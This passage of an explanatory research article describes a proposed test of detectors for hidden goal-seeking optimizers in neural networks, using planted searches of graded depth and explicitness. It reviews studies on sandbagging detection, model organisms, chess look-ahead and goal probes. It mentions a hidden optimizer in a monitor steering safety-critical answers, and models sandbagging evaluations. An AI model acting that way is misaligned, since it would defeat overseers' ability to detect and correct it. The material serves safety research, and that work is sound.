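# Testing agency detectors with planted optimizers of graded strength

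## What the test is and why one planted optimizer is not enough

A graded planted-optimizer test measures how weak a hidden goal-seeking process can become before a detection method misses it. Experimenters build a search process with a known goal into a neural network and run the detection method on it. They then gradually weaken the search, for instance by letting it look fewer moves ahead, and rerun the method after each change until it stops detecting the search. The strength at which detection stops is the method's detection threshold. The test belongs to AI safety research and takes its logic from toxicology, where researchers vary the dose of a substance to learn how much produces an effect.

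Engineers might train a network only to predict, or to infer from evidence what is true, and then find no goals in it when they run a detector. Before the network goes into service, someone has to decide how much to trust that negative result. The test helps because the answer depends on what the detector would have found if the network did have goals.

### The Scientist AI and implicit agency

The Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero is developing as a safer alternative to AI agents, is built around a network of this kind, called the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor as a model that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, the developers rewrite their data so that a sentence from a book is recorded as the fact that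 a certain author wrote it, and the Predictor must estimate whether the sentence itself is true. Training compares the Predictor's answers with a fixed dataset and never rewards it for what happens after someone acts on an answer. A second component, which *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) calls the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments for the Predictor to assess.

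The aim is to avoid implicit agency, which Bengio and colleagues define as "goal-directed behavior that was not explicitly specified by the AI designers". Explicit agency is visible to anyone who reads the code, because engineers wrap a model in a loop that keeps prompting it until a task is done. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces implicit agency to two stages of ordinary training. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals, and reinforcement learning then pushes them towards acting coherently to achieve goals.

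*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced the design, acknowledged that unexpected agentic behaviour could arise in subtle ways. Bengio and colleagues describe a "remaining concern" that an optimizer inside the Predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such an optimizer would either show up in explanations that people can audit or have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors. They also give a formal argument that training seldom produces such a pattern. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect the exchange between Predictor and generator to make hidden preferences easier to discover.

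These reasons come from the design, whereas a detector would supply evidence from the trained network itself. That evidence matters because Bengio, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, proposes using systems with this design as monitors that reject dangerous inputs to untrusted AI agents and dangerous outputs from them. A monitor with preferences of its own could let through the actions it is meant to stop.

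### Optimizers and systems that resemble them

The usual definition of an optimizer in this field comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. Searching here means generating alternatives and comparing their scores before choosing one. A heuristic, by contrast, is a fixed rule that maps a situation directly to a response without comparing alternatives.

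Training is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call a network that learns to run its own search a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Training selects networks for their performance, so the learned objective can differ from the intended one. In their example, an agent trained on mazes where every door is red may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

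On this definition, a network is an optimizer because of how it works internally, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to that. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. For example, Anna might choose each move by following the possible replies through to the end of the game, while Ben looks up Anna's move for each position on a card. They play identically, and Ben's moves look as purposeful as Anna's, although he never compares one move with another. They would play differently only if the rules changed. If three in a row lost the game, Anna could keep her method and reverse her aim, but Ben would lose by following his card.

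Real networks are harder to classify than Anna and Ben. A network has a limited number of computing steps between input and output, and *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that it therefore cannot run an open-ended search and has to approximate one with a series of heuristics. If that is right, search and habit differ by degree, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network is an optimizer leaves out how much of one it is.

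Hubinger and colleagues treat the amount as a variable in a simplified model of their own. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still open. Training has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* different kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of optimization by itself costs *f*(*x*) of them. The remainder goes into tuning heuristics and has to stretch over all *N* situations, so each situation receives

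(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and training favours the *x* that makes this sum largest. If each further bit of built-in search costs more than the last, the best *x* lies where the next bit would cost *N* bits of training. A narrow task then calls for little search or none, and a varied one for more. The model rests on assumptions that its authors themselves call questionable. Still, it gives a reason to expect learned optimizers of very different strengths, including weak ones.

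### Detectors, plants and controls

A detector is any procedure that takes a network and returns a verdict or score on whether it contains an optimizer. Some detectors use only the network's behaviour. Others examine the network's internals, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a given quantity from the activations.

To test a detector, experimenters need networks that they already know do or do not contain an optimizer. A planted optimizer is a search process with a known objective that they build or train into a network. A matched control is a network as similar as possible in behaviour, size and training, but without the search. For a network that plays tic-tac-toe as Anna does, the control would be a network that has learned Ben's card. If a detector flags both, it is responding to good play rather than to search.

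A detector's hit rate is the fraction of planted networks it flags, and its false alarm rate is the fraction of matched controls it flags. A detector that flags everything has a perfect hit rate, so neither rate means much alone.

Good controls are hard to make because planting an optimizer can damage the network, and a detector may then respond to the damage. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets out criteria for model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour they want to study. The behaviour must appear reliably, and the model must stay about as capable as the kind of model it stands for. The paper's comparison of earlier work shows that researchers regularly measured reliability but seldom capability.

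### What a single success leaves open

Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 networks with a planted ten-step search and 5 of 100 matched controls (all figures in this example are invented). A control is then nineteen times as likely as a ten-step searcher to get a clean result, so a clean result is good evidence against a ten-step search. Suppose also that the detector would flag only 10 of 100 networks with a two-step search. The other 90 would get a clean result, compared with 95 of 100 controls, so a clean result would be very weak evidence against a two-step search. A trial with only ten-step plants cannot show whether the detector would flag 10 or 90 of the two-step networks, so someone who knows only that the detector passed that trial may greatly overestimate how strongly a clean result counts against weaker searches.

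A detector can catch one form of a behaviour reliably and often miss another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports an example from a neighbouring field. It tests a statistical detector of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately distorts its results in an evaluation. With the false alarm rate fixed at 10 percent, the detector flagged between 80 and 100 percent of runs with targeted sandbagging, depending on which of three framings the researchers used for the instruction. Under the same framings, it flagged 2 of 11, 2 of 10 and 7 of 10 runs with uniform sandbagging. Reporting only the targeted runs would have overstated how well the detector works.

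*CleanScore* (2026) presents an audit for detecting an unfair advantage on the public version of a benchmark, and measures the audit's sensitivity by planting advantages of several known sizes in real data. With 200 questions, the audit detected a ten-point advantage at least 95 percent of the time, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it detected a five-point advantage only about half the time. With 100 questions, it detected no advantages of up to ten points and only 4 percent of twenty-point advantages. Neither study concerns goal-seeking, but the same reasoning applies directly, because a null result is evidence only against effects the test could have detected.

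There is also direct evidence that strong plants make a detector look better than it is. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described embedding known rewards in toy networks to see whether probes could recover them. It was very easy to find how the first of these networks planned, and he came to regard them as unrealistic for that reason. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a second classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both failed. The networks were simple classifiers without any search, so the result is weak evidence about optimizers, but it shows that a detector can fail even when every network it examines has a known goal, in the loose sense of a task.

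Plants can differ in training method as well as strength. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small language models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of four interpretability methods still differed substantially between training methods. Models that learned the quirk from another model's transcripts were generally much harder to interpret.

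*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. With the best tool, an automated investigator named the behaviour in 58.0 percent of runs overall. The rate was 86.6 percent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger kind, the tool's advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. These planted behaviours are not optimizers, but nothing suggests that detection of planted optimizers would be unaffected by the training method, so a threshold measured on one kind of plant may not hold for another.

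Optimizers that are weak because their search is shallow may not matter. Bengio and colleagues restrict their safety argument to harms that need many coordinated misjudgments or very large ones, and a shallow search may be incapable of either. This reasoning is less convincing for a search that runs rarely. A monitor that follows fixed habits in 99 cases out of 100 and searches in the other would count as weakly planted on a scale of frequency, but that one case could be the one that matters. Which strengths are tolerable depends on the use, and the person who decides needs a threshold to compare with that judgment.

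### Dose, response and the five parts of the test

Toxicologists have the same difficulty with poisons. If a large dose kills every fish in a tank, they don't learn what smaller doses do. So they give several groups different doses, leave one group unexposed, and plot the share of each group that shows the effect. They can then use the curve to find, for example, the dose at which half the animals respond. In a planted-optimizer test, the dose is the measured strength of the planted search, and the response is the detector's alarm. The comparison is imperfect because search strength has no agreed unit like the milligram.

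The full test has five parts:

1. A scale of strength. Candidates are search depth (how many future steps the optimizer compares before it chooses), objective explicitness (how far its goal is a separate quantity that someone could read out and change) and search share (the fraction of decisions that the search makes instead of fixed habits).
2. A way to plant an optimizer at a chosen point on that scale and to verify that it is there.
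3. A detector, with its settings fixed before the trial.
4. A response curve, which gives the hit rate at each dose while the false alarm rate stays constant.
5. A reading of the threshold, the lowest dose at which the hit rate reaches a stated level, such as 90 percent, with a stated statistical confidence.

### Which parts researchers have carried out

The complete test is a proposal. Literature searches up to October 2026 found no published study that runs all five parts, although most of the parts exist separately.

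Planting a known algorithm in a network is the most developed approach. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, so researchers know exactly what the network computes. *Tracr* advises treating success on such networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". *InterpBench* (2024) objects that compiled weights look unlike those of trained networks, and offers transformers that implement a known algorithm with more natural weights.

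Researchers have also graded planning by depth, but to measure models rather than detectors. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) credits a language model with planning at a given depth if it beats random guessing at that depth by a strict statistical criterion. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) finds that Leela, a chess network, processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, with a signal that weakens for more distant moves. Because nobody planted this look-ahead, its true strength at each distance is unknown. The signal could weaken because the network plans less at longer distances or because the instruments detect its planning less well, and only a planted optimizer of known depth would show which.

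Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, come closest to running a graded test. They reason that a policy that does well under sparse rewards, where only a few states pay off, probably has to look far ahead. To apply this idea to language models, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, once with a training signal from a single random token in each sequence and once with a signal from every token. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the models' activations, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems with a signal from one token, ten tokens or all tokens. The classifier ranked the three levels in the correct order, although its training had not included any ten-token models.

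The detector responded by degrees to a graded intervention, and it carried over to new data. However, Xu and Rivera graded the sparsity of the training signal. They did not establish that the one-token models search any more than the others do, and the classifier may have learned to detect a trace of the fine-tuning that has nothing to do with goals. They report an ordering of three levels, but not a hit rate at a fixed false alarm rate or a level below which detection fails.

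## Grading search by its depth

Search depth is the easiest of the proposed scales of strength to define exactly, and an experimenter can reduce it one step at a time. Anna, who follows every line of play to the end of a game of tic-tac-toe, could instead search only two moves ahead and judge the resulting positions at a glance.

Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, give a standard definition. A planner in state *s* can take one of several actions *a*. Each action earns an immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and leads to a new state *s*′. If *V*(*s*, *d*) is the value that the planner assigns to *s* when it looks *d* steps ahead, then

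*V*(*s*, *d*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′, *d* − 1)]

*V*(*s*, 0) = *E*(*s*)

Each time the planner applies the first line, the calculation moves one step into the future. When no steps remain, the evaluation *E* estimates the value of everything beyond the cut-off. The planner then takes the action with the largest total in the brackets. If an action has a partly random result, the planner averages over the possible next states. In a two-player game, the opponent picks the lowest value on alternate turns, a rule known as minimax.

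### Depth, breadth, positions examined and evaluation

Besides depth, searches differ in breadth (how many alternatives they consider at each point), in how many positions they examine, and in how well they evaluate positions at the cut-off. If an experimenter reduces the depth and one of these changes too, nobody can tell which change the detector responded to.

The number of positions a search examines is a poor guide to its depth. A search four steps deep with two options at each point examines 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 positions. A search two steps deep with five options at each point also examines 30 (5 + 25), as does a search one step deep with 30 options.

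Two searches with the same depth and breadth can also examine very different numbers of positions. Suppose a robot on a large open grid can move one square in any of four directions and plans ten steps ahead. It can choose from more than a million sequences of moves, but many of them pass through the same squares. A planner that stores one result for each reachable square at each step needs only 505 results, and it chooses the same action as a planner that examines every sequence. Efroni and colleagues describe a general procedure of this kind, in which the amount of computation grows with the number of reachable states.

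In chess engines, too, the depth of a search does not determine how many positions it examines. Depth is measured in plies, where one ply is one player's turn. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that when the engine Stockfish reports a depth of *D*, it has not examined every line of *D* plies, because it follows promising lines further and cuts unpromising ones short. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) measures the complexity of a chess position by the number of positions an engine examines on the way to depth 24, which requires that number to vary at the same depth. In an experiment on a single chess problem in *Information and Search in Computer Chess* (2011), a search of 20,827 positions reached 17 plies and found the solution. Another search, with different settings for cutting lines short, examined 291,714 positions but reached only 14 plies and missed the solution.

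An accurate evaluation at the cut-off can replace depth. If *E* gave the exact value of every state, a planner that looked one step ahead would choose perfectly. Efroni and colleagues note that a lookahead planner does nearly as well as possible when *E* is close to exact. If *E* is zero everywhere, nothing beyond the cut-off affects the choice.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, put depth and evaluation on one scale. Their planner tries every sequence of *k* actions. It evaluates the end of each sequence with *m* random rollouts, which means that it continues with random actions to the end of the episode *m* times and averages the rewards. With *A* actions available at each step, the effective horizon of an environment is the smallest value of

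*k* + log<sub>*A*</sub> *m*

at which this planner finds an optimal policy at least half the time. One more step of depth multiplies the planner's work by *A*, and so does using *A* times as many rollouts, so the formula counts the two as equal.

In one of their examples, every correct action earns a reward, but the environment gives all the rewards at the end of the episode. The effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the episode, because random rollouts reach the end and collect whatever the first action earned. The planner compares actions only one step ahead but still acts on consequences that arrive much later. An optimizer with a depth of one is therefore not necessarily short-sighted, and experimenters who grade a planted optimizer by depth need to keep its evaluation fixed and report it. Setting the evaluation to zero makes the scale easiest to interpret, because the depth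 is then the furthest ahead a reward can be and still affect the choice.

### When extra depth changes nothing

The nominal depth of a search is the value of *d* set in the program. Some of that depth is unnecessary if a shallower search would have chosen the same action.

Idle depth may be common. Laidlaw and colleagues collected 155 environments from three standard benchmarks, mostly Atari and other video games, and listed every state in each to calculate the best policy exactly. In 104 of the 155, a planner could act optimally by always choosing the action with the best average result when followed by random play. That is a search of depth one with a very crude evaluation. A ten-step search can do no better in those environments, so an experimenter who weakened a plant from ten steps to one might leave its performance unchanged. All 155 environments are deterministic, and the proportion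 could differ where chance plays a part.

An invented example shows how to measure idle depth. A planner chooses between "left", which gives a reward of 1 on the first step, and "right", which gives a reward of 3 on step *k* and nothing before that. The delay *k* varies between problems and is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The planner knows *k*, does not discount later rewards, and uses an evaluation of zero.

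If *k* is 3, a planner of depth 2 values "right" at 0 + 0 = 0 and goes left, while a planner of depth 3 values it at 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 and goes right. A planner of depth *d* counts the larger reward only if *k* is at most *d*. "Right" is always the better choice, so for depths up to 8 the planner chooses correctly in *d*/8 of cases, which is one in eight at depth 1, half at depth 4 and all at depth 8. A planner of depth 20 makes the same choices as one of depth 8.

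Neighbouring depths are hard to tell apart by behaviour. Planners with depths of 3 and 4 disagree only when *k* is 4, which happens in 1/8 of cases. The chance that *n* random problems all fail to separate them is (7/8)<sup>*n*</sup>, so an experimenter needs 23 random problems to have more than a 95 percent chance of seeing them differ at least once. An experimenter who sets *k* to 4 can separate them with one problem. If every problem has a *k* of 1 or 2, the planners will never differ, however many problems the test includes.

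As with Anna and Ben, good choices are weak evidence of search depth. A fixed rule that always goes right looks no steps ahead, yet it is correct every time, even where a seven-step planner fails. To make lookahead necessary, the experimenter would have to add problems in which going right is never rewarded.

Experimenters should report depth together with the fraction of decisions it changes in the test environment. For the four-step planner, the last step changes 1/8 of decisions, and steps two through four together change 3/8.

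### How many steps language models can chain

*The Depth Ceiling* deals with idle depth by using puzzles that a model can solve only by taking every step. Each puzzle is a star-shaped graph, with *k* branches of *m* nodes each running outwards from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections between randomly numbered nodes, along with the numbers of the central node and a target node at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node on the target's branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so a model that does not trace the whole branch can only guess, with a 1/*k* chance of being right.

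The researchers trained each model on one depth at a time and gave it only the correct final answers. The model could not write down intermediate steps, so it had to do all the work in a single pass through the network. They converted accuracy into a skill score,

(accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. They tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passed a given depth if, for at least one of these numbers, a guesser would have had no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring as well. This threshold is strict about luck but undemanding about competence. With ten branches and 100 questions, 26 correct answers are enough. Testing began at a depth of 3, because at a depth of 2 a model can simply return the node next to the target.

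| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, without written reasoning | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The ceilings reflect what training discovers more than what a network can do. Models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models that had learned from five-step puzzles could solve some with as many as eight. Language models that were allowed to write out the path learned to solve twenty-step puzzles in about 20 training updates. An experimenter can likewise plant a deeper search than training alone would produce. But if similar ceilings hold beyond star graphs, optimizers that arise on their own within a single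 pass will mostly be shallow, so detectors most need testing at the low end of the depth scale.

The study also separates depth from breadth. GPT-4o solved puzzles with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in total), but even after fine-tuning it failed on puzzles with two branches of six nodes (13 in total). With ten branches, the small transformer did not learn to name a neighbour of the centre. With fewer but longer branches, it learned to do this but never found the right branch. Larger models overcame the difficulty with breadth but could search only a few steps deeper.

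However, a model that solves this task at depth five is not necessarily comparing futures five steps long. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it starts at the target and follows the connections back to the centre. Each node on the way has only one connection leading back, so the transformer has no alternatives to compare. It chains several inferences together, as a deep search must, but this alone does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search.

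### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

The policy network of Leela, a chess engine, picks a move from the current position without running a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) presents evidence that this network has learned to look ahead in some positions. One of the main methods is activation patching. Researchers copy the network's internal activity for one square from a slightly altered board into its processing of the original board, then measure how far the network's probability for the correct move falls. The effect is unusually large for squares where later moves of the winning line land.

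*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the method to more distant moves and finds that the depth depends on the position. Counting both players' moves, the opponent makes the fourth move and the player makes the fifth. When the fourth move lands on the square the player has just moved to, patching the square of the fifth move has a strong effect if that move goes somewhere new, but almost none if it lands where the opponent has just moved. A single number for the network's depth would hide this difference. The study also finds some breadth. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other.

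The measured depth also depends on the method used to measure it. Probes could decode the opponent's future moves from the network's activations, but patching activations at the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect on the network's choice of move. A researcher who relies on probes may therefore count steps that play no part in the network's decision.

Look-ahead can influence the network without determining its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played after each of its layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Using the selection criteria of the original look-ahead study, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Look-ahead still worked much as usual in the forgotten puzzles.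 Probes could read the later moves of the winning line, and patching the squares of those moves changed the probability of the correct move. The late layers, however, increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

In those puzzles, a detector would be right to flag look-ahead inside Leela, even though a count of the moves that the look-ahead changed might find none. Experimenters could meet the same problem when they plant a search in a network that already has strong habits, because the search may run to its full depth while the habits still determine the action.

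### Depth against breadth in written reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, compared depth and breadth directly. They had 27 language models play one another at four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. For 14 of the models they could read the full written reasoning, which gave them 9,696 traces. Another language model turned each trace into a tree of the moves the player had considered. On a sample of 140 traces, its trees closely matched those a person had drawn by hand.

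Chen and colleagues defined breadth as the number of moves a model considered for its own next turn, and depth as the largest number of plies it looked ahead. Average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. Models that searched more also won more. When they predicted win rate from depth and breadth together, breadth had a positive effect (coefficient 0.075, *p* = 0.0025), but depth had no detectable further effect (−0.015, *p* = 0.82).

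They then asked how much the deeper parts of a tree affected the move that the model chose. To find out, they fitted a version of the lookahead recursion with a dial, γ, that sets the weight of deeper positions. On the model's own turns,

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *E*(*s*) + γ max over *s*′ of *V*(*s*′),

and on the opponent's turns a minimum replaces the maximum. With γ at 1, the deepest positions determine the choice. With γ at 0, the model judges each candidate move by the position immediately after it and ignores the rest of the tree. The best fit had a γ near zero for every model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general evaluation, γ was zero for 10 of 13 models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three.

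An intervention on three of the models supports this result. When Chen and colleagues deleted all the reasoning about the chosen move and had the models decide again, the models changed their moves in 32.0, 38.8 and 60.2 percent of turns. Putting back only the paragraphs about the move itself reduced these rates to between 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Also restoring the paragraphs about deeper positions lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points, so most of the written depth had little effect on the choice of move.

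The finding about win rates should be treated more cautiously than the finding about choices. It rests on only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest contribution from depth. The models may also have done some searching they did not write down. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that stronger human players of this game search more deeply, which suggests that depth can help.

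Still, the study is a serious objection to using depth as the only scale of strength. A model that writes out three plies and acts on the first would rank above one that considers ten candidate moves one ply ahead, although the second may well play better. Experimenters who graded planted optimizers this way could call a plant strong because of steps it never uses, and their detection threshold would be in the wrong units. They could guard against this by making γ adjustable in the plant. Lowering γ while keeping the nominal depth at six would show whether a detector responds to the deep calculation itself or to its influence on the choice.

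### Choosing steps that change decisions

A step in search depth is meaningful only if it changes the planner's decisions in the environment where experimenters test the detector. They can find these steps by running the planner at every depth on the same problems, with the same breadth and evaluation, and counting how often neighbouring depths lead to different choices. Deeper searches usually examine more positions, so a second series of plants could keep that number constant by reducing breadth as depth increases, as in the three searches of 30 positions.

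Equal steps in nominal depth can be very unequal by this count. The table below compares two invented environments for the earlier choice between "left" and "right". In the first, all delays from 1 to 8 are equally likely. In the second, 60 percent of problems have a delay of 1, 30 percent have a delay of 2, 9 percent have a delay of 3 and 1 percent have a delay of 4. "Problems needed" is how many random problems give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one different choice.

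| Change in depth | Equal delays: decisions changed | Problems needed | Mostly short delays: decisions changed | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12.5% | 23 | 30% | 9 |
| 2 to 3 | 12.5% | 23 | 9% | 32 |
| 3 to 4 | 12.5% | 23 | 1% | 299 |
| 4 to 5 | 12.5% | 23 | 0% | No number is enough |

Search depths 4 and 5 are the same dose in an environment where delays are mostly short. A detector that flagged only the depth-5 optimizer there would be responding to calculations that never affect a choice. The fifth step could matter in an environment with longer delays, so experimenters have to repeat the count whenever they change the environment.

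## Grading how explicit the objective is and how much behaviour search drives

Two planted optimizers with the same search depth can differ in how explicitly they represent their goal and in how many of their actions the search chooses. The goal might be a pair of coordinates that an experimenter can find and overwrite, or a pattern across thousands of weights. The search might choose every action or one in a hundred. A detector could miss the search because the goal is diffuse or because the search chooses few actions, so each property needs its own scale.

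### Four forms a goal can take

Suppose a small network steers a robot across an open 5-by-5 grid to a charger in the top right corner. An experimenter could build this network in four ways that all produce the same moves.

If the goal is supplied, the network receives the charger's coordinates along with the robot's position. It calculates how far each neighbouring square is from the charger and moves the robot to the closest one. If the goal is stored, the network makes the same comparison, but the coordinates are two fixed numbers in its weights. If the goal is spread out, the network has learned a value for each of the 25 squares, with higher values nearer the charger, and it moves the robot to the neighbouring square with the highest value. No single number gives the charger's position. The last version has only habits, stored as one instruction for each square, such as "go right". It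 doesn't compare squares, although it may have learned the instructions by copying a network that does.

| Form of the goal | What the network holds | Compares squares? | Changes needed to send the robot to the opposite corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | No goal of its own | Yes | A new input |
| Stored | 2 coordinates | Yes | 2 numbers |
| Spread out | 25 values | Yes | 20 values |
| Habits only | 25 instructions | No | 25 instructions |

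(Five of the 25 values can stay the same because their squares are equally far from both corners.)

Trained networks seldom match one of these forms exactly. Language models mostly work with goals they are given. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, on prompts that each listed two to four small programming tasks. It identified a set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier text, whose outputs carry the next task. The evidence suggests that the model rereads the task list as it writes, compares it with the code so far and works on what is missing, rather than keeping a running copy of its goal.

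*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that is closer to having a stored goal. The network looks for a piece of cheese, and about halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that correspond to places in the maze) mark where the cheese is. The network takes that position from a picture of the maze, so its goal is still partly supplied. It also has a second goal. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and in some new mazes the network goes to the corner instead of the cheese. Three distances in the maze predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it will reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it will. Mini and colleagues located channels for the cheese but not for the corner, so a measure of how explicit one goal is may not apply to a network's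 other goals.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe something close to a spread-out goal, located partly in value-like activations and partly in the mechanics of search. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. It builds plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Targets strengthen the activations along a path, obstacles weaken them, and where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The activations therefore work much like a learned value function. However, although training penalised every step, the activations do not reflect a path's length. The network favours short paths only because they connect to a target sooner.

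Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer. It compares alternatives, but it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition only if a value function that omits part of the objective counts as an explicit representation of that objective.

### Measuring explicitness by decoding and redirection

Decoding measures how well a probe can tell which goal a network has. The goal has to vary, or the probe could be right every time by giving the same answer. If the goal is supplied, experimenters can vary it within a single network. Otherwise they need many networks with different goals, which makes decoding harder. An earlier attempt to read tasks from the raw weights of such a collection failed. The skill score from *The Depth Ceiling* corrects for guessing here too, with *k* as the number of equally common goals. A probe that picks the right one of four charger positions 85 percent of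 the time scores (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.8.

Redirection measures whether changing the decoded quantity makes the network pursue the new goal. Experimenters overwrite the quantity, run the network from many starting points and count only the decisions for which the old and new goals require different actions. They then repeat this with a random edit of the same size:

redirection = (new-goal actions after the edit) − (new-goal actions after a random edit),

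with both terms as fractions of the decisions counted.

Testers should try several new goals, because some are easy to reach by accident. In the robot with a spread-out goal, reversing one comparison so that the network picks the lowest value sends the robot to the opposite corner, but it cannot send the robot to the middle of the grid. Testers should also follow the network over many steps, because an edit can force a move without affecting the goal. Taufeeque and colleagues made the Sokoban network take a different move in 99.7 percent of cases by editing channels that hold only the next action.

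Sen Sharma and colleagues prepared pairs of prompts that shared two finished tasks and differed in the third. Just before the model started the third task, they made 250 of its attention heads read from the other prompt's task list. The model then wrote code for the other prompt's task about 94 percent of the time, even when the two prompts asked for different programming languages. The same task requires different code in another language, so the edit must have changed the model's goal and not just its next few words.

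Mini and colleagues could only partly redirect the maze network. Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send it towards a chosen place. Editing all 11 cheese channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in some other way.

### Why the two measures can disagree

A probe can read a goal from activations that can be changed without affecting the model's choices. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Their probe correctly labelled 83 to 99 percent of goal squares, depending on grid size, although it often labelled nearby squares as goals too. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced some of the model's activations with those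 from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at the positions the probe had read had no effect on the model's choices. The choices shifted only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the action.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a different quantity, how firmly an agent has settled on its next action. A readout predicted that firmness with a correlation of 0.77, although a baseline that used only the length of the agent's reasoning reached 0.64. Steering the same activations towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, as often as a random push of equal size did, so redirection was zero by the formula above.

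One explanation is that probes pick up whatever correlates with the goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans in a Sokoban network, then intervened to check that the plans affected its behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that such probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Edits based on probes for the agent's own moves succeeded in 20.7 percent of cases, compared with 53.2 percent for edits to the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had identified directly.

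Another explanation is redundancy. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped nearly all the other heads in the upper layers from reading the next task, 122 goal heads were enough for the model to carry it out. But when they blocked only those 122 heads, the model still did almost as well as before. Its performance collapsed only when they blocked 250. An experimenter who edited a single copy of a goal could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model wasn't using that goal.

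An experimenter can also redirect a network by copying activations from one run to another, without being able to read what they contain. A poor decoding score may result from the choice of probe. On 11-by-11 grids, Arghal and colleagues identified the contents of squares with 75.7 percent accuracy using a small neural network as the probe, but only 39.1 percent using a linear probe. Reporting the decoding and editing scores separately, with the type of probe and the size of the edit, is therefore better than averaging them into one measure of explicitness.

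### Whether habits alone count as an optimizer

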